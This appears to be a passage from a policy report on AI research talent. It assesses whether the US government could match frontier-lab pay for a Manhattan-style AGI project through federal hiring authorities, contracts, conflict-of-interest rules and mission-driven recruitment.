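At Anthropic's average cost, 1,000 researchers would cost about $1.3 billion a year. That is 0.6 percent of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon alone plans in capital spending for 2026, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Adding fifty star researchers at Deitke's reported rate would raise the total to about $4.4 billion, or 2 percent of Amazon's planned spending.

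The true cost could be higher than $1.3 billion because Anthropic's average includes people who are not researchers, and recruits might want extra money for working in secret or for giving up the chance of large gains on their shares. But even twice that amount would be a small part of the budget for a project that also had to buy data centres and chips.

The Institute for Law & AI, by contrast, argues that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" for federal budgets, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. It is right about the ceilings for most posts, and about the expense for a small agency that wants a standing crisis team. But a national programme on the scale that supporters of a Manhattan-style project imagine could afford the salaries.

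The constraint is mostly legal and applies only to people the government employs directly. The 335 or so remaining critical posts and the 250 well-paid defence posts total fewer than 600, and the defence offices need many of theirs for other work. Congress could fix this by raising two numbers in existing statutes, the limit on critical posts and the ceiling for DARPA. It has already changed the DARPA rules several times.

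The third premise, that no lawful route lets the government match the labs' pay, is false as stated, because the government could match it today through a contract with a lab. But it cannot put 1,000 researchers on its own payroll at lab rates without a new law.

### Objections to paying more

Very high salaries would probably cause resentment. A manager on $197,200 might supervise someone earning six times as much, and the President's salary is only $400,000. Some of the money might also go to the wrong people. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave retention pay to employees without mission-critical cybersecurity backgrounds. A contractor-run laboratory would reduce the resentment, because its researchers would not share a pay scale with civil servants, but it could still reward the wrong people.

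Political resistance could be more serious. OPM must send Congress a yearly report with the name and salary of everyone who receives critical position pay. A list of millionaires would be easy to attack while other federal employees face a pay freeze. But the administration that proposed the freeze also approved $400,000 salaries for its minerals dealmakers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls federal wages uncompetitive for AI roles in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) and recommends that OPM use its powers to raise them.

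Shares are harder for the government to match. It could pay cash equal to the value of a share grant on the day a lab would have made it, and some people would prefer this because shares can fall in value. Staff on leave from a lab might keep the shares they already have. Neither option gives researchers new shares that might triple in value, a possibility many will have in mind after Anthropic's listing.

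### The remaining gap under each route

The table compares the most that the government could pay through each route with Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million.

| Route | Most the government could pay per year | Remaining gap | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule post with incentives | $253,100 | $1.03 million | Yearly limit on total pay |
| Senior scientific post or defence expert | $292,300 | $0.99 million | Yearly limit on total pay |
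| Critical position pay at the minerals rate | $400,000 | $0.88 million | Current approval does not cover AI research |
| DARPA hiring authority | $438,450 | $0.84 million | 140 posts, six years at most |
| Contractor-run laboratory | About $671,000 | $0.61 million | Limit on reimbursement |
| Tech Force, on leave from a lab | About $200,000, plus shares from the lab | Depends on the shares | About two years |
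| Defence exchange with a company | Nothing; the lab pays | None | Lab must agree, four years at most |
| Critical position pay with special approval | No fixed limit | None | About 335 posts |
| Contractor-run laboratory with an exception | No fixed limit | None | Exception must be narrow |
| Contract with a frontier lab | The lab's own pay | None | Less government control |

A researcher paid Deitke's reported $62.5 million a year would earn about $62 million less under any fixed pay ceiling. OPM's director could in theory approve that salary too, but would then have to report it to Congress and name the researcher. The government seems far more likely to contract with the researcher's current employer.

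## What a researcher would give up, and whether mission could make up for it

A government that pays less than the labs could still hire researchers willing to earn less. The usual objection to a Manhattan-style AGI project rests on the assumption that there are too few of them. Whether that is true depends on how much a researcher would lose and how much of that loss the work itself could make up for.

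### The cost of a three-year term

For someone who leaves a lab for *T* years, the loss is the sum over those years of

lab salary + value of the shares that would have vested − government pay

Suppose a hypothetical researcher earns a lab salary of $400,000, plus shares vesting each year that were worth $1 million when granted, and leaves for three years at the $197,200 cap. If the share price hasn't changed since the grant, the researcher loses $1,202,800 a year, or about $3.6 million over the term. Most of this is equity forfeited by leaving. If the share price has tripled, $3 million would have vested each year, and the total loss is about $9.6 million. If it has halved, the loss is about $2.1 million.

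Even at DARPA's salary ceiling of $438,450, the same researcher would lose about $2.9 million at the original share price. Taking leave from the lab would help much more than a higher government salary if the shares kept vesting, because the researcher would then lose only the difference in salary, about $610,000.

The formula ignores tax, which would reduce the loss considerably, and anything that happens after the term. A researcher might come back with rare experience and get a larger grant of shares, or come back after three years of secret work with nothing to show a new employer. The researcher would also lose access to the lab's tools. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Bharat Chandar, 2026) points out that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones. The median OpenAI researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human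 labour. A good researcher would probably ask about the project's models and chips before the salary.

The same formula gives very different results for a newcomer and for someone who joined early. The figures below are again invented and ignore tax and spending. Both earn a lab salary of $400,000, but the early employee's shares have tripled.

| | Newcomer | Early employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $0.5 million | $40 million |
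| Shares vesting each year | $1 million | $3 million |
| Wealth after three years at the lab | $4.7 million | $50.2 million |
| Wealth after three years in government | $1.1 million | $40.6 million |
| Loss | $3.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Loss as a share of wealth at the lab | 77% | 19% |

The early employee would lose more money than the newcomer but would hardly have to live differently. The newcomer would give up the money to buy a house in San Francisco, and perhaps the chance to no longer need a paycheck.

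Many people may be in the early employee's position. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees hold more than $10 million each and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If these modelled figures are even roughly right, hundreds of researchers could afford to work for the government. But people who keep working when they no longer need the money presumably like their jobs.

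### Limits on selling Anthropic shares

Much of this wealth is still on paper. Companies that list on a stock exchange usually make insiders agree not to sell their shares for a time, a restriction called a lock-up. Anthropic's lock-up let current and former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders, sell up to 10 percent of the group's restricted holdings from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Non-founder employees can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, as Fore reported at the listing.

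More shares are released after later earnings reports, until all of them can be sold after about a year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says that about 1.3 billion restricted shares, from all holders, will become sellable on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and that the added supply could push the price down. The price has already moved from $97.17 at the first day's close to $88.30 at the second and about $105 on November 30, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*.

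An employee who left for a government job this winter would therefore have to keep most of their vested shares for months. Most employees could tolerate the financial risk, but the legal problem is bigger.

### Conflict-of-interest law

18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. It also covers the financial interests of the employee's spouse, minor children, and any company with which the employee is negotiating a job. Regulations exempt only small holdings of listed shares, in the low tens of thousands of dollars.

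This law would clearly cover some decisions in an AGI project, such as choosing which lab gets a contract or judging a lab's model against a competitor's. A researcher with $40 million of shares in one lab would have to stay out of such decisions, sell the shares, or get a waiver. The law might not cover decisions about how to train a model, because their effect on Anthropic's shares might be too indirect.

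The official who appoints an employee can grant a waiver if the employee's financial interest is not large enough to threaten the integrity of their work. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received waivers in 2025, partly because the holdings were a small share of his wealth. An early Anthropic employee may have nearly all their wealth in one company, so the same reasoning would count against giving them a waiver.

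Officials who sell assets at a gain normally owe capital gains tax, but 26 U.S.C. 1043 lets them defer it if the Office of Government Ethics certifies that the sale is needed to avoid a conflict. They must put the proceeds into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days. At the top federal rate of 20 percent, deferring the tax on a $40 million gain keeps $8 million invested. The official also ends up with a diversified portfolio, which a financial adviser might have recommended anyway. The deferral does not cover income tax on newly vested shares, and part-time special government employees cannot use it.

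Taking leave from a lab while shares are still vesting costs a researcher the least, but it also creates the conflict of interest that is hardest to remove. The researcher has a financial interest in the lab but cannot sell shares they do not yet own.

A lab cannot simply make up the difference in pay, because 18 U.S.C. 209 bars outside employers from paying executive branch employees for their government work. The law lets employees stay in a former employer's genuine benefit plans, including stock bonus plans, so some shares may be able to keep vesting under a lab's normal rules. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had paid five departing executives lump sums to make up for their lower government salaries. The Supreme Court held that the ban does not cover severance paid before the person enters government. An unusual payment of that kind can now disqualify the recipient for two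 years from matters in which the former employer is a party.

Section 209 has an exception for people who serve the government without pay. In both world wars, "dollar-a-year men" ran parts of the war effort while their companies kept paying them. A lab could in principle keep paying a researcher who joined the government today if an agency had legal authority to accept unpaid work, but Section 208 would still apply.

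These statutes cover federal employees. Researchers employed by a contractor-run laboratory would instead be subject to the conflict-of-interest rules in its government contract, which could be looser or just as strict.

### How much pay scientists give up for other things

Economists have measured how much salary scientists will give up for the freedom to publish. The best-known study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), surveyed biologists who had several job offers at once and compared the offers each person had received. The sample had 66 biologists with 166 offers. Stern compared offers made to the same person because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which distorts comparisons between scientists in different jobs.

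Stern found that employers that let scientists publish offered the same person about 25 percent less than employers that did not. The discount vanished when he compared offers across people instead, as one would expect if abler scientists get both higher offers and more freedom to publish. The 25 percent result held when he accounted for stock options, bonuses and promotion prospects, but the discount became smaller and only marginally significant when he excluded academic jobs. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not.

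Even if scientists accept exactly 25 percent less pay in exchange for publishing, that is far too little to close the gap for AI researchers. Going from Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million per employee to the $197,200 cap is a cut of 85 percent. If the finding holds, a secret project that forbids publishing should also have to pay scientists more. The extra might be small for someone already at a frontier lab, since those labs keep many results secret too, but it would be larger for a professor.

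Averages may not matter much, though, when a project needs only a few hundred people. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to take jobs with and without the right to publish. The answers varied widely, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about the same trade-off, and again only some were unwilling to give up publishing. If attitudes to public service vary as much, a project could hire the people most willing to serve. But abler scientists in the first survey wanted more money to give up publishing, so the people who would accept less may not be the ones the project wants.

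All three studies concern publishing, and two of them asked people about hypothetical jobs. The best evidence on what AI researchers actually do comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census data on jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
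| Top 1% of AI researchers in academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | $1.55 million |

Researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities, but published 64 percent fewer papers. The earnings are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options.

Money clearly matters, since the share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Yet even at the end of that period, only about 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers left for industry in a year, so many stayed in jobs that paid much less.

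Some of those who stayed may never have had an industry offer, and the data end before the recent sharp rise in lab pay. More importantly, a professor who turns down a lab keeps tenure, students, a choice of research topics and the right to earn outside income, none of which a Manhattan-style project would offer. Akcigit and colleagues also count every employer outside higher education as industry, so their figures cannot show how researchers compare a lab with a government job.

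### Researchers who took less

The closest modern test of whether mission can make up for lower pay is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The top salary is about a sixteenth of the average that OpenAI's London staff reportedly receive, and close to the US General Schedule cap in dollars. The institute still hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as chief scientist and Jade Leung from OpenAI as chief technology officer.

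This is evidence that a government can recruit senior people from labs on government pay. Paul Christiano is a similar example in the United States. He led work at OpenAI on making AI systems safe and joined the federal AI safety institute in 2024, although he came from a nonprofit he had founded rather than directly from a lab. But these institutes test models, study their risks and publish much of what they find. Someone who would give up money to check the labs' work might not do so to help a government win a race. The early recruits also joined when lab shares were worth far less than they are now.

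Other researchers have given up or risked money without joining a government. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of advanced AI, after four months there and two months before any of his shares vested (Mills 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, believing that this would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

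Both cases show that some researchers will put their beliefs ahead of a lot of money, but they are poor evidence that such people would join a Manhattan-style project. Coxon told Mills that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and a national race to AGI would add to that pressure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters at a protest that called for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

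Researchers have also refused larger offers from other labs. In July 2025, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab and that none had accepted, though Tulloch later did. Those who stayed kept shares in a young company that might become very valuable, so they could get rich either way. The same is true of most people who choose one lab over another for its values.

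Anthropic tries to find out how much its recruits care about money. One applicant recalled being asked in an interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026). The answers probably reveal little, since candidates can guess what the interviewer wants to hear and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The question reflects Dario Amodei's doubts about whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Mills. If he is right, the staff who would lose the largest share of their wealth by leaving are also the ones who care most about money.

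### The Manhattan Project precedent

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, earned about $10,000 a year in 1943. That is $190,865 in 2025 dollars, according to Slashdot's *Top AI Salaries Dwarf Those of the Manhattan Project*, which relays an Ars Technica article, and almost exactly today's General Schedule cap. Supporters of a new project could argue that the government once hired the world's best physicists for this money and could do so again.

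Los Alamos roughly matched what the physicists already earned, since full professors at leading universities then made about $5,000 to $10,000 a year. In the loss formula, lab salary and government pay would be about equal, and the value of lost shares would be zero. The Manhattan Project therefore does not show whether scientists would give up most of their income for a mission.

The Los Alamos scientists did give up other things. They moved their families to a remote mesa, let the Army censor their mail and stopped publishing. They did this in a declared war, with the draft in force, and many of them were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build the bomb first. At least one of them, Joseph Rotblat, lost that willingness when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and he left in late 1944. Most of his colleagues stayed until the war was over, and then many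 of the senior ones went back to their universities.

### When the mission points away from government

Many AI researchers have strong views about what their work is for, and these views can make a government job less attractive. Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide.

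A researcher who joined Anthropic because of such limits would have good reason to avoid a project run by the same department. At the lab, they could help set limits on how a model is used, but in a secret government programme officials would set them. The dispute may even have helped the company. Mills notes that its Claude app topped the US app store charts afterwards.

The company's employees surely do not all agree with its decision. Other labs have kept working with the military, and some researchers would consider that work a duty. But resistance to it predates this dispute and extends beyond one lab. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

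Supporters of a national project can reply that an emergency would change people's minds, as war did in the 1940s. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2013, when engineers from Google and other companies came to repair HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, after its failed launch. One of them, Mikey Dickerson, then left Google to lead the new US Digital Service, which hired technologists on capped federal pay for terms of up to four years. It attracted a couple of hundred people, which would be a useful number for an AGI project, though they gave up much less than a lab researcher would today.

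Researchers might plausibly accept government pay during a war, or if there were clear evidence that a hostile country was about to build AGI first. The case is weaker for an emergency that AI itself caused. A disaster involving an American lab's model might persuade some researchers to help the government build a safer one, but others would conclude that nobody should build such models. Those willing to help would still have to wait for security clearances before they could start.
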